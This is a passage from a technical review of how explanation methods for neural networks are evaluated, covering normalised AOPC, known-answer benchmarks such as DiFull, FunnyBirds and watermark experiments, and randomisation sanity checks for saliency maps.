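This fixes the halved probabilities, since the factor of one half cancels. The two linear models still score 0.75 and 0.90, because both outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all the inputs are removed. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses this normalisation to make comparisons between models and tasks fairer. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also divides each score by that of a random explanation. The linear models' scores still differ after this step,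 at 1.20 and 1.44, because a random order averages 0.625 on both.

### Normalising by the best and worst order

Edin and colleagues instead place each score between the lowest and highest AOPC possible for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

The paper's algorithm uses this form. An equation in the paper instead subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would make 0 the perfect comprehensiveness score. With the algorithm's form, the perfect explanations of both linear models get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible values. The explanation that swapped the second model's top two features gets a comprehensiveness of 0.77.

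Finding the limits takes the most computation. An exhaustive search tries all $N!$ orders of a text's $N$ words, about 479 million for 12 words. A program that stores its results needs only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ runs of the model, one for each combination of missing words, because the output depends only on which words are missing. That number doubles with each extra word, so longer texts need an approximation.

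Edin and colleagues use beam search. To find the highest AOPC, it builds orders of removal step by step:

1. Start with no words removed.
2. Extend each order kept so far by every word that is still left.
3. Keep the $B$ orders with the largest total fall, and discard the others.
4. Repeat until every order is complete, then take the best one.

A second search keeps the smallest totals to find the lowest AOPC. The cost grows with $B \times N^2$.

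On the OR model, a narrow beam search can miss the maximum AOPC. All four first removals leave the output unchanged, so a search with $B = 1$ has to break the tie arbitrarily. If it removes $x_3$, its best next step is to remove $x_4$, and it ends with an AOPC of 0.40, when the true maximum is 0.60. Beam search can only underestimate the highest value and overestimate the lowest, so a normalised score above 1 or below 0 means the search was too narrow.

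A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but AG-News, a set of short news texts, needed 1,000. They suspect, but haven't verified, that words in these texts must be removed together to change the prediction. By the formula, a 37-word AG-News text with a beam of 1,000 takes about 16 times as much computation as a 132-word film review with a beam of 5. For BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, an input of 100 features took about a minute on a high-end graphics processor, and an input of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A study needs to find the limits only once for each model and input, however many explanation methods it tests.

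### How much the rankings change

The experiments covered twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. Each model was a version of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2 trained on one of the datasets. The methods included Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and raw attention weights.

An exhaustive search on 339 short Yelp reviews found that the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp reviews. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second. The models differ in both architecture and training data, so the comparison can't show which difference causes the gap.

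Edin and colleagues then compared the rankings before and after normalisation with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
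| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On Yelp, the sufficiency correlation of 0.47 means about a quarter of model pairs changed order, while the comprehensiveness correlation of 0.87 means about one pair in fifteen did. The low correlation of 0.25 for AG-News is based on only three models. These form three pairs, so reversing one pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

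The rankings of methods within a model were bound to be more stable. Normalisation applies the same formula, with the same limits, to every method's score on a given input, so it can't change the order of the methods for that input. It can change their order only in averages over many inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. A difference of 0.02 becomes 0.4 if the range is 0.05, but only 0.04 if the range is 0.5. The high correlations therefore show that normalising is usually unnecessary when a study compares methods on one model, but not that the ranking of methods is correct.

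Edin and colleagues question eleven published studies that compare AOPC scores between models. Five propose training procedures to make models more interpretable (Chen and Ji, 2020; Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021; Bhalla and colleagues, 2023; Li and colleagues, 2023; Xie and colleagues, 2024). Two train models to explain themselves better (Liu and colleagues, 2022; Resck and colleagues, 2024), and one adds a layer for interactions between words (Sekhon and colleagues, 2023). The other three analyse explanations in different settings: Hase and colleagues (2021), Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) on unfamiliar kinds of text, and Nielsen and colleagues (2023) on robust and non-robust models.

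*Normalized AOPC* doesn't rerun any of these studies, so it is unknown how many of their conclusions would change. The paper also recommends normalising when models differ only in their seed. This follows from the argument about limits, but the experiments don't test it because no two of the twelve models share both an architecture and a training dataset.

### What normalisation leaves unexplained

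Normalisation doesn't remove the shift away from training data that deletion causes, since its limits are calculated from the same damaged inputs as the score. GPT-2, for example, has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words in its input with the token that marks the end of a text. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar. They suspect that end markers in the middle of a sentence may change the output even when the words they replace are unimportant. Comparing GPT-2 with BERT therefore also compares two replacement tokens.

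Large differences can remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT but only 0.44 for RoBERTa, with both models trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that attribution methods make simplifying assumptions, such as independence between features, that fit RoBERTa less well. The two models might also react differently to mask tokens. Training both on texts with missing words and repeating the test would help separate these explanations.

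The normalised scores can also differ when the attributions are equally correct. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are $(0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15)$ for both the OR model and the AND model. Ranking the features by these values gives:

| Model | Normalised comprehensiveness (1 is best) | Normalised sufficiency (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| AND | 0.73 | 0.00 |

No ranking is best on both scores for either model. In the OR model, comprehensiveness rewards putting both members of a pair at the top, because the output falls only when both are removed. But sufficiency rewards putting one member of each pair at the top, because that is enough to keep the output at 1.

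Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove more generally that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank two explanations of the same output in the opposite order from another of the three. They argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, so an evaluator has to justify what the explanation is supposed to claim. Comprehensiveness is the right measure for someone who wants to know which words would change the decision if removed, and sufficiency for someone who wants a short extract that supports the same decision.

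### Comparing models by rank correlation instead

The single-patch test of Hesse and colleagues avoids the problem of scale in a different way, because it uses only the order of the patches within each image. Halving every fall in the logit leaves that order unchanged, so a difference in scale can't affect the score. The four toy models show how this compares with the other measures, using the true weights for the linear models and Shapley values for the other two:

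| Model | Comprehensiveness | Normalised by empty input | Normalised by limits | Rank correlation, single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First linear | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First linear, outputs halved | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second linear | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OR | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| AND | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Rank correlation is undefined for the OR model because no single deletion changes the output, so there is nothing to rank. Normalised AOPC can handle this kind of redundancy because it removes features in combination. But it leaves in place a shift that the single-patch test reduces with extra training. Using such training for AOPC would require inputs with every number of words missing, from one to all.

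Rank correlation also depends on how many patches a network uses. Suppose one patch out of 16 decides the prediction and the others have tiny effects. A map that ranks the decisive patch first and orders the other 15 at random has an expected rank correlation of only 0.18, although its normalised comprehensiveness would be close to 1. If a network spreads its evidence over all 16 patches, more of the differences between patches are large enough for a map to rank correctly. Raw comprehensiveness therefore tends to be higher for a network that relies on a few features, while rank correlation can be lower. A study that compares networks by rank correlation should also report how the logit falls are distributed over the patches.

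## Can data with a known answer settle which method is right?

Deletion tests infer which features matter from how a network reacts to damaged inputs. Researchers can instead choose or build the data so that they already know which features an explanation should mark. But they usually know only what the data contain, and the explanation is supposed to describe what the network does with the data.

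### When the background matters

Localisation scores use the object's position as the right answer. Besides the Pointing Game and the share of attribution within the object's outline, both covered earlier, a third common score is box overlap. To compute it, researchers draw a box around the highest attributions, then divide the area it shares with the object's true box by the total area the two boxes cover.

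All three scores assume that the network recognises the object by the object itself, but Rao and colleagues point out that networks also use the surroundings. Suppose the upper half of a photograph shows a cow and the lower half shows grass, and a network computes its "cow" score as

$$f = c + 3g$$

where $c$ is 1 if the cow is visible, $g$ is 1 if the grass is visible, and both are 0 otherwise. Hiding the cow lowers the score by 1 and hiding the grass lowers it by 3, so the correct attributions are 1 and 3. For box overlap, the tester keeps the pixels with at least half of the highest attribution.

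| Map | Pointing Game | Share on the cow | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: cow 1, grass 3 | Miss | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong: cow 4, grass 0 | Hit | 1 | 1 |

If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, and explanation maps are scored by how well they match the cow's known location, a map that highlights the cow gets a perfect score even though it is wrong. The correct map, which highlights the grass, fails. Someone who wants to find out whether the network relies on the grass needs the map that failed.

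The assumption also distorts comparisons between networks. For a second network with $f = 4c$, the correct map has a share of 1 on the cow, so a perfect explanation method would score 1 on this network and 0.25 on the first. If a new training procedure raises localisation scores, this may mean only that the network relies more on objects. That is one possible interpretation of localisation results for adversarially trained models.

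The grid pointing game, the four-photograph test from Rao and colleagues' same-layer comparison, avoids much of this problem. The grass is in the same photograph as the cow, so marking the grass doesn't lower the map's score.

The grid game assumes instead that the other photographs contain no evidence for the class. To make this more likely, the researchers used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. But confidence compares the classes within one photograph. If the network gives a photograph of a husky a logit of 12 for "husky" and 7 for "malamute", and the other classes are negligible, it is 99.3% confident. The photograph may still contain strong evidence for "malamute" compared with a photograph of a bus.

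Rao and colleagues give an example of a grid with two kinds of dog. The occlusion map for the first dog also marked the second, because the network's score for a class depends on the whole grid. They conclude that many maps that appear to fail the grid game may correctly show features that the network uses.

### Cutting the connections

Their DiFull setting removes this uncertainty by changing the network. Each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately, and its own copy of the final classifier scores it. The score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on any pixel outside it, so any attribution elsewhere is wrong. This holds for any weights, so the test needs no assumption about what the network learned in training. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class.

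Grad-CAM fails this test at its usual layer. In a simple case, the feature map has one position per photograph and comes from a filter that responds to dogs. The filter's activity is 8 at the top left and bottom right, where the dogs are, and 0 elsewhere. The model's output score equals the activity at the top left, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four positions to get a weight of 1/4, then multiplies the whole feature map by that weight. Both dogs get an attribution of 2, which gives a localisation score of 0.5. Input×Gradient multiplies the activity by the gradient at each position, so the top-left dog gets 8 and the other gets 0, which gives a perfect localisation score.

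This failure requires a gradient that varies between positions. The same-layer comparison showed that an ordinary ResNet has no such variation at its last convolutional layer. DiFull therefore shows that Grad-CAM can credit pixels that have no influence, but not that it does so on an unmodified ResNet. Rao and colleagues note that the risk is greater for networks that rely on one fixed region of the image. A milder version, DiPart, still scores each photograph separately but lets information cross the borders between photographs in the convolutional layers, and its results are similar.

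A good result on DiFull is weak evidence that a method is accurate. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient are almost perfect at the input, but this is nearly guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. The test also doesn't measure whether a map marks the right pixels within the correct photograph. LRP does well too, but Rao and colleagues show that rewiring a network without changing its outputs can make some LRP rules give high attributions to pixels with no influence.

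### Birds with removable parts

DiFull can show which pixels don't matter, but not which of the rest matter most. To measure this, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 images of 50 artificial bird species for *FunnyBirds*. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The images also vary in viewpoint and lighting, and contain random background objects.

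The program deletes a part by rendering the bird again without it, which leaves no hole in the image. The network is also trained on birds with missing parts, so these images resemble its training data. If the remaining parts fit four species, the training label gives each a probability of one quarter.

The researcher knows which parts each image contains and which sets of parts are enough to identify the species, but not which of these sets the network uses. Suppose the beak and tail are enough to identify a species, and so are the wings and feet. One of the checks in *FunnyBirds* compares the explanation with the sufficient set it matches best. An explanation that marks the beak and tail would get a perfect score even if the network looked only at the wings and feet.

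Another check measures the network rather than the data. It removes one part at a time and correlates the drops in the logit with the attributions, as does the single-patch deletion test that the same group developed later. This assumes that a simplified model, in which each part acts separately, describes the network well enough. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this needn't be true.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions, had the highest overall score. Integrated Gradients had the best average score among the methods that work on any network. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance, even when they found the right ones. The researchers note that this may be a limit of attribution maps in general, since one number per feature may be too simple to describe a deep network.

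### Informative features, ignored features and suppressors

Many benchmarks plant a feature in the training data that predicts the label, such as a mark that appears mostly on one class. The researcher knows the mark is informative, but has to assume the trained network uses it. If two features each predict the label perfectly, a network can classify every image correctly with one and ignore the other. An explanation map that leaves out the ignored feature is then correct, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. The researcher can check the assumption by testing the network on data in which the mark no longer predicts the label. If its performance falls, the network relied on the mark.

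The opposite case came up with the artificial data for ROAR, where the best linear model used features that did not predict the label in order to subtract shared noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple example. The class $z$ is either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is random noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

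The second feature is a suppressor variable, which helps only by cancelling noise in another feature. With $x_2$ alone, a model could do no better than guess. But if $x_1 = 4$, the class could be 1 with noise of 3 or −1 with noise of 5, and $x_2$ shows which. For a case with $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the input is $(4, 3)$ and the common measures give:

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
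| Integrated Gradients and SHAP, baseline of zeros | 4 | −3 |
| Fall in the output when the feature is set to zero | 4 | −3 |
| Covariance with the output, over all cases | 1 | 0 |

Only the covariance assigns the suppressor no credit. Keeping only the top-ranked feature doesn't reliably solve the problem. If $x_2$ recorded the noise at half strength, the model would be $x_1 - 2x_2$, and the suppressor would have the larger weight.

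Wilming and colleagues also calculate the scores for noise that is only partly shared between the features. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and deletion-style tests all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The covariance measure and three other approaches give it exactly zero, because they use the statistics of the data as well as the model. The analysis covers one linear model with two features, and Wilming and colleagues note that real suppressors will rarely be completely unrelated to the target.

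Whether credit for a suppressor is an error depends on what the explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, which makes zero the right answer for $x_2$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists methods that break this rule, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) warns against reading the weights 1 and −1 as equal contributions. A doctor looking for signs of a disease would want this definition, since she can't learn anything about the disease from $x_2$ alone. But the output depends on $x_2$, so an engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor measuring $x_2$ breaks needs a map that marks it. Knowing how the data were generated doesn't settle which purpose the explanation should serve.

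### The watermark experiment

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution methods distinguish informative features from uninformative ones in image networks. They wanted to know whether maps mark a feature because it predicts the class or because it is salient, meaning that it stands out visually. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, added a light, translucent watermark to some of them, and trained networks in three settings:

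- Confounded: the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced: it is on half of the photographs of each class.
- No watermark: none of the training photographs has one.

Each setting had 25 small convolutional networks, trained using five splits of the data and five seeds. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. The confounded networks reached 0.92 on data with the same pattern as their training data, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both. This difference shows that the confounded networks had learned to use the watermark, which a planted-feature test needs to establish.

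The study then explained each test photograph with and without the watermark, using five methods at their default settings. Two were Integrated Gradients and its relative GradientSHAP, both with a baseline of zeros. The others were Deconvolution, which resembles Guided Backpropagation, and two versions of LRP. The score is the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole image, so 1 means that these pixels get no more than the average. On cat photographs with the watermark, the scores were:

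| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

On the same photographs without the watermark, every score was between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, scored 1.79 on the photographs with the watermark.

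Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in these scores each factor explained:

| Networks compared | Watermark present in the test photograph | Training setting |
|---|---|---|
| All three settings | 45% to 67% | 8% to 31% |
| Confounded and balanced only | 61% to 70% | 2% to 3% |

They conclude that salience affects attributions far more than what the network has learned does. The second row is the best evidence. The two groups of networks clearly differed in how much they relied on the watermark, but their maps barely differed. That small difference is statistically significant, but the analysis uses test photographs as the unit and averages over the five networks from one split. It therefore doesn't show how much the difference would vary between training runs.

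The high scores for networks that had never seen a watermark are weaker evidence, because an unfamiliar mark can change a network's output. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 on the balanced ones. The balanced networks may also have used watermark pixels as suppressors, to recover the picture underneath. In both cases, a faithful map would highlight the watermark even though it is unrelated to the class. The score also ignores the sign of the attributions, so it can't show whether the watermark counted for or against "dog", which is where the confounded networks ought to differ most. Comparing the attributions with the change in each network's logit when the watermark is added would show how much of the attribution to the watermark was justified.

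### Brightness and inverted colours

A second experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and changed the brightness of entire images. The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels. In the confounded setting, the researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The confounded networks again relied on the manipulation, and their AUROC of 0.97 fell to 0.64 on balanced data.

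In every training setting, four of the five methods gave the lightness channel a larger share of the attribution in brightened photographs and a smaller share in darkened ones. Dark and bright photographs were equally informative about the class, so informativeness can't explain the difference. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave the channel a larger share in both dark and bright photographs only when training was confounded, as one would hope from a method that reflects what the network learned.

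Clark and colleagues also repeated the watermark experiment with inverted colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures stayed the same and the newly trained networks performed equally well, but some of the results reversed. GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks but showed no visible shift for the third group. Deconvolution still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present, as did LRP-αβ in at least some settings.

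The baseline probably explains much of this reversal. For a bright pixel with a value of 0.9 in a network that computes $f = 2x$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives an attribution of $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. Under the inverted encoding, the pixel's value is $x' = 0.1$ and the same function is $f = 2(1 - x')$, so the attribution is $-2 \times 0.1 = -0.2$. Its absolute value is one-ninth as large, although neither the picture nor the decision has changed. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the first attribution is relative to black and the second is relative to white. The same effect could explain why Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP attributed more to the lightness channel in bright photographs.

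These results are a serious warning about maps made with default settings, but they cover only one simple type of convolutional network and no alternative baselines, so they do not show that every attribution method ignores the model.

### Do failures and rankings carry over to natural data?

A test with a known answer can rule out a method for a particular purpose, even if it can't rank methods on natural photographs. DiFull alone is enough to rule out Grad-CAM for anyone who needs a guarantee that pixels without influence get no credit. Grad-CAM's failure follows from its formula, so it should recur in any network where the same feature matters in one place and not in another. Rao and colleagues found similar results on seven convolutional networks, and on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

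Rankings are less secure, since even on the same artificial birds, the order of RISE and Input×Gradient changed from one network to another. Hesse and colleagues write that their findings "appear to translate well to real data", but they base this on agreement with earlier work and did not rank the same methods on natural photographs in that study. Adding real backgrounds and textured parts hardly affected their results, but the networks learned to ignore these additions, so this was a weak test of whether the findings carry over.

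The group's later single-patch test on ImageNet allows a rough comparison. As before, BagNet came out well ahead, Integrated Gradients did better than RISE and Input×Gradient, and taking absolute values lowered the score of Integrated Gradients. The agreement is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the tests' shared design, since both train the network on images with missing content and then delete one piece at a time.

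Planted features are often easy to see, so the salience results give a reason to doubt rankings based on them. A method that favours bright or high-contrast regions would find an artificial lesion in a brain scan whatever the network had learned, but could miss a real lesion that resembles the surrounding tissue. Clark and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks in which the informative features match the rest of the image in brightness, contrast and other statistics.

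## What do tests with randomised models show?

If an explanation method highlights bright or high-contrast regions whatever the network has learned, it should give nearly the same map for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. Neither test requires knowing the right explanation, so both are easy to apply to new settings. For example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects in a picture.

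### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test works as follows:

1. Explain an image with the trained network.
2. Replace some or all of the weights with random numbers.
3. Explain the same image with the altered network.
4. Measure how similar the two maps are.

Researchers can randomise all the weights at once. In cascading randomisation, they instead randomise the layers one after another, from the output layer down, and compare the maps at each stage. They can also randomise a single layer and leave the others unchanged, to find out which layers the map depends on.

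For the label test, the researchers shuffle the training labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8. They then train a new network until it gets more than 95% of these labels right. It can only do this by memorising them, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. The researchers compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and to smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. They used four similarity measures: rank correlation with the signs of the attributions, rank correlation of the absolute values, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and a correlation between the directions of edges in the maps. The weight test gave these results:

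| Method | Effect of random weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes, though SSIM stays high on Inception v3 | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | Signed rank correlation falls to zero, but the other three measures stay high | Depends on the measure |

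Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, so it inherits the fine detail of the latter. Similarly, in the label test, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also used a network that estimates children's age from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same architecture with random weights.

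"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concludes that methods that fail its randomisation tests are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging, where the explanation has to reflect the model or its training data. It also warns against judging saliency maps by eye, because an edge detector produces pictures much like some of the maps.

Part of the similarity can come from the architecture, which the trained and random networks share. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that sums the positive responses of one random 3×3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. That pattern is constant within a uniform area and changes at edges, so even the plain gradient outlines objects. A map that ignores the weights may still contain information about the architecture, but not about what the network learned.

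### The sign of the attributions

The mixed results for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient arise because both methods multiply by the input. Take six pixels from a picture of a digit, $(0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1)$, where 0 is blank background. Suppose the gradients at the four digit pixels are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ for the trained network and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ for the random one. Input×Gradient then gives

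$$\text{trained: } (0, 0, 1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad \text{random: } (0, 0, 1, -1, 1, -1)$$

The correlation between these maps is 0. After taking absolute values, both maps are $(0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1)$ and the correlation is 1. The digit's shape remains because any gradient multiplied by zero is zero.

Signed comparisons suit these methods better, since the sign shows whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly in which Integrated Gradients passes the weight test when the signs are kept. But many programs display only the absolute values. Failing the test on absolute values still matters for users of those programs, because they could mistake the random network's heatmap for the trained network's.

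### When one object fills the picture

The maps of a trained and a random network can also look alike because both networks respond to the same part of the image. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A trained network uses the digit because it determines the label, and a random network has nothing else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the correct map could mark the digit for both networks, so similar maps are not evidence about the quality of the explanation method. They suspect the same of ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object. The label test probably has this problem too, since a network that memorises shuffled labels for digits also has only the digit to use.

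Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look at something that a random network has no reason to single out:

- Half digits: they cut off the bottom half of 50% of the digits, and the network has to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- Digits with shapes: they add a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture. One network has to name the digit and another has to name the addition. Both reach 99% accuracy.
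- Pairs of photographs: each picture combines a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from another group, such as a baboon. The right answer is always the class from the first group. A ResNet18 reaches about 77% accuracy.

With both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, the random network's maps of the pairs mark both photographs, while the trained network's maps mark only the espresso. Both methods pass because the two networks now depend on different parts of the picture, and the maps show the difference.

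To combine results from several tasks, Yona and Greenfeld average the difference between the maps over the tasks $t$ that an image $x$ might come from:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. Suppose the ordinary digit task and the half-digit task are equally likely. A whole digit then comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3, because whole digits appear half as often in the half-digit task. For Guided Backpropagation, the difference is close to zero on the ordinary task but large on the half-digit task, so training affects its maps on average.

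Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confound. I think it is closer to an interaction, because both maps in each comparison explain the same image, and the task affects how much training changes the map. Their evidence is also limited to example maps, without similarity scores. The examples show that Guided Backpropagation can reflect which object a network uses, but not that it reflects subtler differences between networks.

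The task also cannot explain why the plain gradient changed on the ordinary images but Guided Backpropagation did not. If the right map is nearly the same for both networks, a faithful gradient map should be too. Noise in the gradient is one possible explanation.

### How a noisy method passes

Imagine a useless method that flips a coin for each pixel and returns 1 or −1. It might give $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ for the trained network and $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ for the random one. SSIM multiplies two terms. The first compares the average values of the maps $A$ and $B$, and equals 1 when the averages are the same. The second measures how far the maps vary together:

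$$\frac{c + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{c + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

The constant $c$ is small, say 0.01. Both maps have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0. The score is therefore $1 \times 0.01/2.01 \approx 0.005$, while two identical maps would score 1. By this measure the coin-flipping method is almost perfectly sensitive to the weights, although it doesn't use them. It passes only because its maps don't correlate with any other map, even one it produces for the same network on a second run.

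Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance between two maps cannot be negative, an uncorrelated random map gives the lowest expected SSIM. They prove similar results for rank correlation and a normalised squared error. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage over methods with smoother maps.

Most methods produce a mixture of information and noise. Suppose a map is the sum of three independent parts: one that stays the same when the weights change, one that depends on the randomised weights, and noise. The correlation between the trained and random networks' maps is then

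$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{same}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{same}} + \sigma^2_{\text{weights}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here are three invented methods, with a control that compares two maps of the same trained network with fresh noise in each:

| Method | Variances (same, weights, noise) | Trained against random | Trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Noisy | 1, 1, 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
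| Coin flips | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Randomisation halves the correlation for both the noisy method and the clean one, and changes nothing for the coin flips. Without the control, the noisy method looks far more sensitive to the weights than the clean one. A gradient is always the same for the same image, so in practice this control needs two slightly different copies of the image.

### What random upper layers leave unchanged

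Cascading randomisation also has its own problem, because it leaves the lower layers intact until the end. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on the grass, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must then leave the grass blank before and after randomisation, so the two maps have to be partly similar. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. The LRP maps still marked faces and the outline of a fish, and gave little relevance to a lake surface and grass.

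Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in one group is 10 times as strong as every input in the other. Randomise the weights, and consider the cases in which the strong group's total contribution is positive. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the weak group contributes at least as much is

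$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(10) \approx 3\%$$

Even if the weak group has 10 times as many inputs, the chance is only about 10%. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore usually stay prominent in the map.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the originals and the LRP map barely changed. The map was right to change so little, because the network's behaviour had not changed much either.

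In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), shuffling the weights of a single layer reduced the rank correlation between the maps to about 0.1 for three of the four layers, but the correlation was 0.92 for the fourth. The method may have missed a real change in the network, or the fourth layer may have little effect on the network's output. The correlation alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a study should report how much the output changed as well as how much the map changed.

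Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in the weight test but clearly beat the gradient methods in a test that replaces important patches of the image with blurred ones. They take this as a sign that the weight test ranks methods badly. But deletion tests like this one can favour smooth, compact maps, as Song and colleagues showed for tests with retraining. The two kinds of test may have opposite biases, so their disagreement doesn't show which ranking is right.

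### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems. They first compared cascading randomisation with the reverse order, from the input layer upwards. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either order, but the maps changed more when randomisation started at the input. Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected, changed substantially in this order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

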